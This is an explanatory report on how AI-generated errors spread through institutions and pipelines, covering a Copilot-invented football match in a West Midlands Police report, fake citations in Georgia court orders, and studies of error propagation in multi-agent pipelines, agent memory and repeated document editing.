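The letter doesn't include the manager's question or Copilot's reply, so Copilot may have made up the match or misread a web page. Either way, the police seem to have made the mistake of not checking a fixture list in the seven weeks between the search and the report.

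*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), by the then chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, found that some of the intelligence report's contents had bypassed the force's intelligence unit. The officer responsible for intelligence in the operation did not help prepare the report, but the force's most senior leaders approved it. The safety group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

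### What the false match changed

The group decided on the ban on 16 October, a week before it received the written report containing the invented match, so the dates don't support the idea that the match led to the ban. But the commanders had already heard the claim when they recommended the ban, and the group used the report to reconsider its decision on 24 October.

Other claims from Copilot may have mattered more. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee reports in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that some of the force's main claims about disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Violence broke out there around Maccabi's match against Ajax in November 2024, and the force's view of that violence was the "tipping point" for the ban. The gold commander put some of these claims in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision. The committee doesn't specify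 which of the letter's claims came from AI.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report and traces only the West Ham match to Copilot. Several of the others look like ordinary human exaggeration. The report stated that 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty in Amsterdam. The force's own notes recorded about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors there were 1,200. The commanders had mentioned 5,000 officers, but for a match in Paris. The report also claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. According to the Dutch police, the only person thrown in was a Maccabi supporter, and the attackers were apparently pro-Palestinian. The force had read official Dutch reports that confirmed this.

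Nearly all of these errors made the visiting fans look more dangerous. Cooke blames confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits an existing belief. Banning Copilot would have kept the invented football match out of the report, but probably not most of the other errors.

The ban also had some basis in fact. The police had credible intelligence that some local people were being urged to arm themselves, and Cooke accepts that the match was high-risk. Nobody can know what the group would have decided if the report had been accurate.

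The committee criticises the group for not challenging the police, since the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The criticism seems fair, because a safety panel has to rely on the police for secret intelligence but can check a football result itself.

### How the force explained the error

On 1 December 2025, Guildford told the committee that the false match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and blamed a Google search. Three days later he learned about Copilot, and on 12 January he wrote to the committee to correct his evidence.

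The committee accepts that nobody had told Guildford and that he did not intend to mislead. But it calls his failure to find out "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because its members had asked him about AI five weeks before his second appearance. By then, other people in the force knew. His denial spread much as the false match had, because he repeated what his staff had told him without checking it.

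On 14 January the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had no confidence in the chief constable, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). In *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*, the MP Valerie Vaz describes asking Mahmood which officer had signed off the evidence. Mahmood replied that the final decision on the force's recommendation had been the chief constable's.

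Guildford retired that week. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), said it was still interested in his actions. In August the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, along with a senior officer and a staff member, for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not reached any findings.

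### Two invented cases in a judge's order

In the Georgia case, Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce from Nimat Shahid in April 2022 and served notice by publication, a method for people whose whereabouts are unknown. The court granted the divorce that July. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her.

The Georgia Court of Appeals' opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) describes how Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, then filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial court ruled against Shahid in an order that cited two of them. According to the order, Lynch had prepared it. Judges sometimes sign an order that one side's lawyer has drafted, so the lawyer's citations can become the court's.

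Shahid appealed and pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. In her reply, Lynch ignored the point and cited 15 cases, of which seven were invented and four were real but irrelevant. She cited one of the invented cases to support her request for legal fees. The appeals court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could impose. It did not decide whether Shahid was right about the notice.

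Judge Watkins writes that the irregularities suggest generative AI, but that the court "can only speculate" that AI prepared the brief. The court also made no finding on "who (or what)" put the fake cases into the order. News of the case nevertheless spread as an example of AI misleading a judge.

One piece of evidence in the opinion is weak. Watkins notes that 73% of the brief's citations were bogus and calls this consistent with a general-purpose language model, because researchers had found that such models gave false answers at least 75% of the time. But those researchers had asked old models, such as GPT-3.5, about a court's main ruling, so their figure doesn't predict what share of a brief's citations a model would invent. Better evidence is that inventing so many plausible citations by hand would take a lot of effort for no obvious benefit. AI is therefore the likely source, but nobody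 has established this.

A later Georgia case removes that doubt. In September 2025, less than three months after the Shahid opinion, a judge denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder. The order, largely written by a prosecutor, had at least nine citations that were fictitious or didn't support the point. The prosecutor first told the state's Supreme Court that she didn't believe those citations had been in her version. She later admitted that she had used AI for her briefs and the draft order without checking the citations.

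In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (May 2026, available on FindLaw), the Supreme Court cancelled the order, suspended the prosecutor from practising before that court for six months, and barred both sides' lawyers from writing the new order. It also urged trial judges to review draft orders carefully, since they may have been written using AI.

### What an official signature adds

Appeals courts presume that trial courts follow the law, which gives a judge's order extra protection. Esaam argued that the appeals court could not review the trial court's findings of fact because Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. That argument normally works because of the presumption, which Shahid overcame only by showing that the two cases did not exist. If she hadn't looked them up, a ruling based on invented law could have stood.

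An approved police report has no such legal presumption, but it had a similar effect in Birmingham. One officer told Cooke that the force had based its main media messages on the written report. The report's errors then reached the public as the considered view of the police.

The most likely explanation in both cases is that each reader assumed somebody earlier had checked. The silver commander received the claim about the match from an intelligence manager, and the safety group received it from the police. The trial judge received the citations from a lawyer, who had a professional duty to get them right. Sources like these are normally good reasons to trust a document.

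But an approval is evidence only if the person approving has checked something. A commander who forwards a claim unchecked adds no evidence, but the next reader can't tell because the signature looks the same either way. The same problem can arise when the reviewers are AI models. A short note of what the reviewer checked, such as "fixture not confirmed, Copilot search only", would have helped the safety group more than another senior officer's approval.

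### A film in a police report

Some American police departments use software that drafts incident reports from body camera recordings. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported that the software wrote in one draft that an officer in Heber City had turned into a frog. A sergeant explained that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. If this is right, the software treated all the audio, including the film, as an account of the incident.

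The story is uncertain. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports an earlier version, which Heber City's police chief told the city council in October. He had heard it from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan, and in this version the film was "like, 'Harry Potter'". There may have been two similar incidents, or one whose location changed as people retold it. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeats the FOX 13 version.

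A supervisor would immediately spot a frog in the report. A crime drama on the same television would be more dangerous, because the software might add a threat or a gun, and a supervisor who hadn't been there would have no reason to doubt it.

### Safeguards for police documents

West Midlands Police suspended its officers' use of Copilot, and the suspension was still in place in March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). In August the head of Police.AI, a policing centre for AI, told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports the pause but wrongly says the invented match was between Maccabi and Aston Villa.

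The inspectorate's final report recommended stronger quality checks on intelligence produced with AI. It also recommended that members of safety groups declare any use of AI and have a person verify the results, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). A declaration would have helped in Birmingham, where the chief constable didn't know about the unauthorised Copilot search.

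California's SB 524 requires police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the AI's first draft. The second requirement is probably more useful, because a defence lawyer can compare the draft with the signed version and see what the officer changed. Draft One, a widely sold report-writing product, did not keep its original drafts when The Park Record described it in 2025. It added a statement that the officer had reviewed the report in detail, but departments could turn this off.

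David Ferguson, who heads an association of defence lawyers in Utah, worries that officers who read an AI's account will absorb it into their own memories and then testify to it. A saved draft could also help here, since it would at least show which details the software had supplied.

There seems to be no published study of whether California's rules reduce errors. The best available evidence on making officers read their drafts comes from a small trial in Summit County, Utah, where six deputies used Draft One for 90 days. The sheriff's office turned on a setting that puts obvious errors into every draft, which deputies had to correct before continuing. A sergeant said this forced them to read the report, but it also made the time savings less impressive, and the office dropped the product. Some of the time such software saves may therefore come from careless reading. Even with the setting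 on, a deputy who finds an obvious planted error may still miss a subtle real one.

Heber City had the setting switched off, and its police chief hadn't known about it. He expected supervisors to catch any faulty reports.

### Safeguards for legal citations

Courts have mostly responded with penalties and with rules that require lawyers to check their work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites one state's new rule that filings must include verification that their legal authorities exist and are accurately cited. Nobody seems to have tested whether such rules work. Georgia's experience is discouraging, because its Supreme Court already required lawyers to check their filings carefully when the prosecutor in the Payne case filed hers.

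Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly fake citations. According to the company Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December. The database therefore grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day afterwards.

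Charlotin counts only matters that reached a court decision, including some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. His totals miss fake citations that nobody noticed, so they don't measure how often lawyers cite fake cases. The growth shows that penalties and rules have not stopped the problem, but lawyers also use AI more than they did, and the totals might have risen faster without the rules.

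Checking citations with another AI tool may not be enough. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found that legal research tools with retrieval still gave invented or false information 17% to 33% of the time, though newer tools may do better.

An ordinary database search is more dependable for checking whether a case exists. If the trial court had run one before the judge signed the order in Shahid's case, it would have caught both fake citations. A search would also have caught seven of the eleven bad citations in Lynch's appeal brief. The other four were real cases, so someone would have had to read them to discover they were irrelevant.

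## A wrong figure passed through four AI agents

A wrong number is harder to trace than a fake case. The case keeps its name as it passes from a lawyer's brief to a judge's order, so anyone can look it up, but the next person to receive a wrong number may use it in a calculation and pass on only the result. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this problem in a pipeline of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. An *agent* is a model with a role, and often tools, that carries out one or more steps of a task.

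They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether a pipeline has one. Their results give good reasons to check early, but the early checks in the experiment also had an advantage that the late check lacked.

### From a cost to a conclusion

The researcher agent extracts figures from a company's official filings, which the other three agents don't see. The analyst calculates growth rates and ratios from the researcher's text. The writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the reviewer checks that the report is internally consistent.

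The paper's example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount the company spent making what it sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, and the planted error changes it to $71.2 billion.

| Agent | What it does with the wrong figure |
|---|---|
| Researcher | Reports a cost of $71.2 billion |
| Analyst | Calculates "an 8.3% YoY increase" (year on year) |
| Writer | Describes "significant cost headwinds" that reflect "supply chain disruptions" |
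| Reviewer | Approves a "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning" |

The analyst can do the arithmetic correctly and still get a false result. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. The true cost of $63.1 billion would then be a fall of about 4%, so the writer explained a rise that never happened. The reviewer has no reason to object, because the report is internally consistent. Changing $71.2 billion back to $63.1 billion now would leave both the growth rate and the explanation wrong.

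This example is probably an illustration and not one of the errors in the experiment, because it raises the cost by 12.8%, while the experiment changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40%.

### How detection fell

Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the pipeline's work on 140 questions about real company filings. They changed the numbers just after the researcher's step, so that every error had to pass through the other three agents. Of the errors, 270 were in dollar amounts, 49 in percentages and 27 in other large numbers.

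Two checkers then examined each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without seeing the right answers. The other was an ordinary program that compared the numbers with the right ones.

| Output of | GPT-4o | Number-matching program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
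| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both checkers lost the most ground at the analyst's step, where raw figures became calculations. The reviewer's step made little difference.

Some of this fall may be harmless. The percentages are shares of all 346 errors, so an error that the writer left out of a short report would count as undetected. In a second version of the pipeline, with no checks, 92.2% of the errors were still in the analyst's output but only 65.9% were in the writer's. The 23.7% that Singh and Pawar describe as surviving undetected therefore probably includes some errors that were no longer in the text. Most of the errors (244 of 346) were flagged by at least one checker at every stage.

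A model that can't see the filing has to judge whether a number is plausible or remember the real one from training. When five models checked the researcher's output, they detected from 51.4% of the errors (Llama-3-70B) to 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B). Qwen caught 98.0% of the errors in percentages and 85.6% of those in dollar amounts, which are harder to judge by plausibility. Singh and Pawar call this limit on detection a structural ceiling. The ceiling may keep rising for public companies, since newer models may remember more published accounts, but that would not help with a private firm's figures.

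### Checks at every handover

The main experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles. The first had no checks. The second ran the number-matching program on the final report. The third ran it at each of the three handovers and flagged the figures for the next agent to correct.

| Version | Errors left in the final report | Reports with no planted error |
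|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60.7% | 26 of 140 |
| One check at the end | 58.4% | 28 of 140 |
| Checks at every handover | 16.2% | 96 of 140 |

No agent came after the final check, so it could detect errors but not change the report. Its 58.4% is a second measurement of a pipeline without corrections, and the 2.3-point difference from the first is probably due to chance. The experiment therefore compares correcting errors early with not correcting them at all.

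For a fair test, the end check would have to send the report back to the writer. The detection figures allow a rough estimate of the result. The number-matching program still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output, so an end check that fixed everything it found would leave at most about 33%. That is twice as many as the handover checks left, but far fewer than 58.4%. The estimate is generous to the end check, because agents don't always make the corrections they are told to make. It also relies on a figure from a pipeline that ran on a different model. Early checks would probably still do better, because correcting one figure before the analyst uses it also prevents the false growth rate and the false explanation.

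The checks also compared figures with the right answers, so they rejected a correct value only once in 266 interventions. An office that automates its reports has no answer key, so its checks would have to find the right number in the filing. They could pass a figure that the researcher copied from the wrong year or line, because that figure is in the filing too. Such a mistake is harder to catch than a number shifted at random by 15% to 40%.

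### Checks that miss the same errors

The three handover checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, which means that 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% escaped them. Singh and Pawar multiply these rates to predict how many errors escape every check:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

If the three checks had failed independently, together they would have caught 89.4% of the errors, but they caught only 76.9%. The first check missed 85 errors. The other two together caught 5 of those, while independent checks would have caught about 48. All three checks ran the same program with the same reference figures, so if the program could not match a number at the first handover because of its format or rounding, it was likely to miss that number again.

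The escape rates are also flawed because they are shares of all 346 errors, even though many were no longer in the text when the later checks ran.

| Handover | Errors still in the text | Caught, of all errors | Caught, of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst to writer | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer to reviewer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

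By this measure, the second check was almost as good as the first. The third was clearly weaker, so some errors are harder to catch in prose. But the 89.3% escape rate overstates how weak it was.

Singh and Pawar also advise that the first check is worth more than the other two combined, but this is doubtful. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's output, so the analyst must often have kept a wrong number after the check flagged it. The large fall, from 70.2% to 24.6%, came after the second check. Without any checks, the share fell much less at that step, from 92.2% to 65.9%. Catching the same error twice seems to have helped a great deal, though only a version with the first check alone could settle how much that check contributes by itself.

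The handover checks also seem to have lowered the quality of the reports. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the wrong number was removed but never replaced with the right one, which left a gap in the report. Another model rated the reports for quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 3.93 with handover checks, 4.44 with the end check and 4.16 with no checks. The end check couldn't have improved the reports, so a difference of 0.28 can evidently arise by chance, and the true loss of quality is uncertain. The rating model also couldn't see the right answers, so it gave no credit for accuracy.

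### The compounding formula

People often use a simple formula to argue that long chains of automated steps must fail. If each of *m* steps goes wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance that no step goes wrong is

(1 − *p*)^*m*.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual example. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90.4% chance of completing 10 steps without an error, but only a 36.6% chance of completing 100.

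The arithmetic is correct, but a chain can contain errors and still produce a correct result, unless every error persists and makes the result wrong. Real errors are often correlated, harmless or corrected along the way.

First, errors at different steps can be correlated. Suppose one filing in a hundred is an unreadable scan, every step goes wrong on that filing, and no step goes wrong on any other. Each step still has an error rate of 1%, but 99% of the hundred-step chains contain no error.

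Correlation helps a chain of steps in this way, but it harms a set of checks. Suppose five models vote on an answer and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors,

(1 − *ρ*) × (error rate if independent) + *ρ* × *p*,

where *ρ* is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. They put *ρ* at about 0.4 for copies of one model, which raises the error rate to about 2.1%. For models from different companies they put it at about 0.08, which gives about 0.5%. So a second opinion is worth more when it comes from a different kind of checker, and the three identical checks in the Boeing pipeline were a poor way to get one.

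Many errors are also harmless. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to the individual tokens in a model's output, citing work that found only about 9% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text. They propose separate error rates for the few tokens that matter and the many that don't. The same reasoning works for steps. If only 5 of 100 steps can spoil the result, a 99% success rate at each of those 5 gives about a 95% chance of a good outcome. A company's main cost figure, however, is a detail that matters. Arbuzov and colleagues combine other people's findings and don't fit their formula to data, so it describes what could happen but doesn't measure how reliable any particular system is.

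The formula can also overestimate accuracy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models long, repetitive tasks. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed faster than it would have if errors were independent. A short trial of a pipeline could therefore miss a failure that appears only in longer runs.

### Agents that repair errors

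Corrections change the prediction most. Suppose each step spoils a correct result with probability *p* and repairs a wrong one with probability *r*. Over a long chain, the share of correct results settles at

*r* / (*p* + *r*).

With *p* at 1% and *r* at 10%, about 91% of results are correct after 100 steps, and the share stays there in longer chains. The compounding formula gives 36.6% because it sets *r* to zero.

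Some pipelines correct more errors than they introduce. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes 500 runs in which models refined one another's answers. In chains of three agents, a score for invented content fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. But factual consistency also fell slightly at each handover, which is odd and is a reason not to rely on a single score.

These agents were refining an existing answer, while Singh and Pawar's analyst and writer had to produce something new from what they received. An agent refining an answer has much more reason to question it than an analyst calculating a growth rate, who also had no filing to consult.

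Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, counted repairs and new errors separately. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked it out, and a critic reviewed the result. Claude Sonnet 4, as executor, turned a wrong answer into a right one in 10.0% of cases and did the reverse in 0.25%. Other models in the same role repaired far less, so *r* depends heavily on which model is the executor.

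Barrak also compared simple handovers with structured ones, in which the pipeline validates each answer and passes it on in a fixed format. Structured handovers did better in 17 of 24 comparisons, the same in 2, and worse in 5, by at most 2.3 percentage points. The largest gain came on programming questions, where the score of a pipeline of three copies of Claude rose from 61.4% to 97.6%.

Simple handovers worked poorly partly because later agents trusted earlier work too little. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone answered 99.2% of the programming questions correctly. With simple handovers, two pipelines that began with Gemini and ended with GPT-4o scored only 71.7%, close to the 69.3% that GPT-4o scored alone. GPT-4o seems to have replaced many correct answers with its own. With structured handovers, the same two pipelines scored 99.2% and 98.4%.

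The answer to each question was a single letter, so a change like the one from a cost to a story about supply chains couldn't happen. The best pipelines were also barely more accurate than Gemini alone, and structured handovers made the work slower and more expensive. A similar handover for a financial report would include each figure's page in the filing, so that later agents could look it up. Singh and Pawar suggest testing this kind of handover but didn't try it.

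### Measuring what each agent does to an error

The compounding formula treats every agent alike. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called REPA that measures how each agent responds to an error and uses these measurements to predict the effect on the whole system.

They run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, and a separate score shows whether the change made the output worse or corrected it. If an agent's inputs differ by 0.6 and its outputs by 0.3, it has halved the difference, so its multiplier is 0.5. A multiplier above 1 means the agent amplifies errors.

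For a chain of agents, the method multiplies their multipliers together. Three agents with multipliers of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 would pass on 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.48 of the original disturbance. If an error can reach the final answer by several routes, the method adds the results for each route. The full version tracks four kinds of error at once, including false facts and irrelevant content, so it uses matrices instead of single numbers.

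Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models, with the agents arranged in six different ways. Its ranking of conditions by how much error they would pass on had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that skipped the steps in between. REPA was only slightly better than the simpler method at predicting the size of the effect, and was off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It could help a developer find the fragile parts of a pipeline, but not estimate how many reports will be wrong.

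In the same study, the loss of accuracy depended on how many agents received the false information. When all the agents that read the shared input got the same false fact, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent got it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents presumably still had the correct text, which could outweigh the error. In the Boeing pipeline, no agent after the researcher had the correct text, so one early error had the same effect as giving every agent false information.

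This suggests giving the source to more than one agent. Giving it to all of them uses many tokens, and giving it to the first is not always best. Yu and colleagues supplied retrieved evidence either to the agents at the start or to a single agent that REPA selected. Supplying it to the selected agent gave more accurate results on all three models and used fewer tokens. The test had no planted errors, so it shows where evidence is useful but not where a check would catch the most mistakes.

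### Mistakes that agents remember

Some agents store notes from finished tasks and read them before starting new ones. A mistake can then outlast the pipeline that produced it.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents that used their own past work as examples. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The table shows how often each succeeded under four rules for what to store.

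| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

When a new task resembled a stored one, the agents tended to produce similar outputs, which helps if the stored work is right but otherwise spreads its mistakes. To confirm that errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same stored examples with the correct paths filled in. It immediately did better. When the agent stored every task, it fell further behind this error-free version over time.

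An agent can also store general rules that it infers from its work. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong rule could return after it is deleted. When the agent follows the rule, a record of what it did goes into memory. That record remains after the rule is deleted, and the agent could later study it and infer the same rule again.

Wang and colleagues compared agents that kept their rules with agents that wrote new rules for each task and then threw them away. Both kinds kept records of past tasks. Throwing the rules away worked better in all four settings. The gain was 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks, but only 3.3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks.

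The evidence that wrong rules lead to more wrong rules is weaker. Rules associated with poor results were more often derived from other such rules, but hard tasks could explain the poor results in both cases. A direct test of wrong rules used only 30 tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of them with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones, so the results with wrong rules and with no rules differed by about one task.

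Even correct rules can hurt performance. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule before storage, an agent that relied on stored rules improved its success rate on a shopping task from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the vetted rules to the agent that normally threw its rules away lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. A rule that worked for one purchase may not suit the next, and an agent that rereads the records can take the new task into account.

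Singh and Pawar recommend checking any claim before an agent writes it to memory. A bad check can be worse than storing nothing. The driving agent succeeded less often when a model filtered new entries to its memory than when nothing was added. The filter that worked best could see the right answers, as could the handover checks in the Boeing pipeline.

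## Twenty rounds of editing the same document

In the Boeing pipeline, the wrong figure entered once, at the start. When a model edits the same document many times, each edit can add a new error, and the next edit starts from the damaged version. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and textile patterns. After 20 edits, the three best of the 19 models had lost about 25% of the content on average.

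### A ledger split and merged again

Each test starts with a document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. A model edits it, then a fresh session receives the edited version with an instruction to undo the change. A perfect editor would return the original, so the researchers could score the result without writing correct answers. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits. Each session also receives some related files that it doesn't need, as it might in an office.

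One document is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one edit, the model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. A new session then reverses this by merging the files into a single ledger in date order. Another edit converts the amounts to euros.

Each version of a document can be fully grounded in the one before it and still be wrong. Suppose the ledger has 120 entries, and the first session leaves out a $40 train ticket. The second session receives files with 119 entries in total and no sign of the omitted one. Even if it merges them perfectly, the ticket will still be missing. If the next session converts the amounts to euros, its total will match the entries but be too low.

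*Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes a small test of the same problem, in which researchers altered facts in an agent's working notes. The agent often noticed the change while the search results behind the fact were still in its context. It never recovered when the researchers altered a fact it had recorded before its context was reset. These are observations from individual runs, not measured rates, but they support the idea that a model needs the original evidence to notice an altered fact.

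### How much survived

The table gives average scores for six of the models, where 100% means the original came back intact. The last column shows what would have remained if every round trip had lost the same proportion as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
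| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | under 0.1% |

Compounding the initial loss rate overestimates the total loss, as it does for chains of agents. For GPT 5.4, this gives 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 56% remaining after ten round trips, but the model kept 71.5%. Its loss per round trip fell from 5.7% at the start to under 1% at the end. After 100 edits it kept 58.7%, whereas a constant rate would have left about 5%.

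This is partly because most documents in the test had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips repeated earlier ones. When the researchers repeated a single pair ten times, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content, compared with 66.9% when it worked through a variety of edits on the same documents. They expect ten different pairs would have done more damage. Loss might therefore slow less in an office where every request is new.

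Averaging over different documents can also make the loss appear to slow. Suppose half of the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 11.4% in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten it is about 65%, well above the 56% expected if every document lost 5.7% each time, although no document's rate of loss has changed.

The real losses were uneven too. In 45% of GPT 5.4's runs, no single round trip lost 10 points or more. Round trips that did lose that much accounted for about 81% of its total loss. The average loss of 25% poorly predicts the loss for any one document, and a user who finds no errors in the first few edits has learned little about the next one.

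Python code survived best, with 17 of the 19 models preserving at least 98% of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose. In a separate test on five fields, GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% in documents of about 10,000.

Weak models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, while the newer Claude models mostly did so by altering it. Alterations may be harder to notice, because changing an amount in a ledger doesn't make the ledger shorter, as deleting an entry does.

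OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models, but there seem to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for them. They probably do better, given that GPT-4o scored 14.7% and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%.

### What the score measures

A loss of 25% refers to a document's score, not to the share of its words that are wrong. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with the original's. In a recipe, for example, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. An ordinary text comparison would treat the second change as smaller, because it affects only one character.

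Laban and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 as a judge of whether two versions meant the same thing. When the versions were of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the programs' scores. Models used as judges tended to overrate documents with serious errors. Asking a second model whether anything important has changed is therefore a weak safeguard.

During development, some of the programs rejected correct documents because of trivial formatting differences. The researchers inspected low scores and made the programs more tolerant, but this problem may still cause some of the sudden large losses.

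The test can also miss bad edits, because a high score shows only that the content survived, not that the model did what the user asked. If the model puts the train ticket in the file for software costs, merging the files by date returns the ticket to its proper place and the score is perfect. A treasurer who used the separate files would still have reported the wrong totals. A model that reviewed a sample of the edits judged about one in six to be only partly complete, and partial edits are probably easier to reverse.

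### Translating a story a hundred times

A document can also drift when nobody asks for its content to change. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the story was about a bus that had received a $50,000 fine. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it.

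The number 50,000 stayed in every version, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. A check for the number alone would have passed every version. This drift goes beyond the loss of qualifications in a single summary, because in each round the model reinterprets the mistakes from the previous one.

Texts kept many more of their facts when they went through French, German or Dutch than through Thai, Chinese or Vietnamese. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen less of some languages in training. In the most complicated chain, which used four other languages and two models, only about 5% of the facts still matched the original after ten rounds, and 4% did after 100.

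Rephrasing in English also caused drift, even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve the full meaning. Texts drifted fastest when three different models took turns.

Llama-3.1-8B preserved more of the original when the prompt told it not to add, omit or modify any detail. Lowering the temperature also helped. With it close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds of translation through French and then stayed level.

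That levelling off makes sense because a model at such a low temperature nearly always chooses the most probable word, so a text that one round leaves unchanged should stay unchanged in later rounds. GPT 5.4's small losses when it repeated one pair of edits may have a similar cause. But a stable text can still contain errors from the first two rounds, and new kinds of edit can disturb it. The experiments used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the tests of prompts and temperature covered just 30 texts.

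### Whether real systems would do better

In May 2026, Laban and colleagues published a clarification, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of editing with little human checking, not a measure of overall ability or of whether users get what they need. They also write that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. This is plausible, but they give no figures for how much these help.

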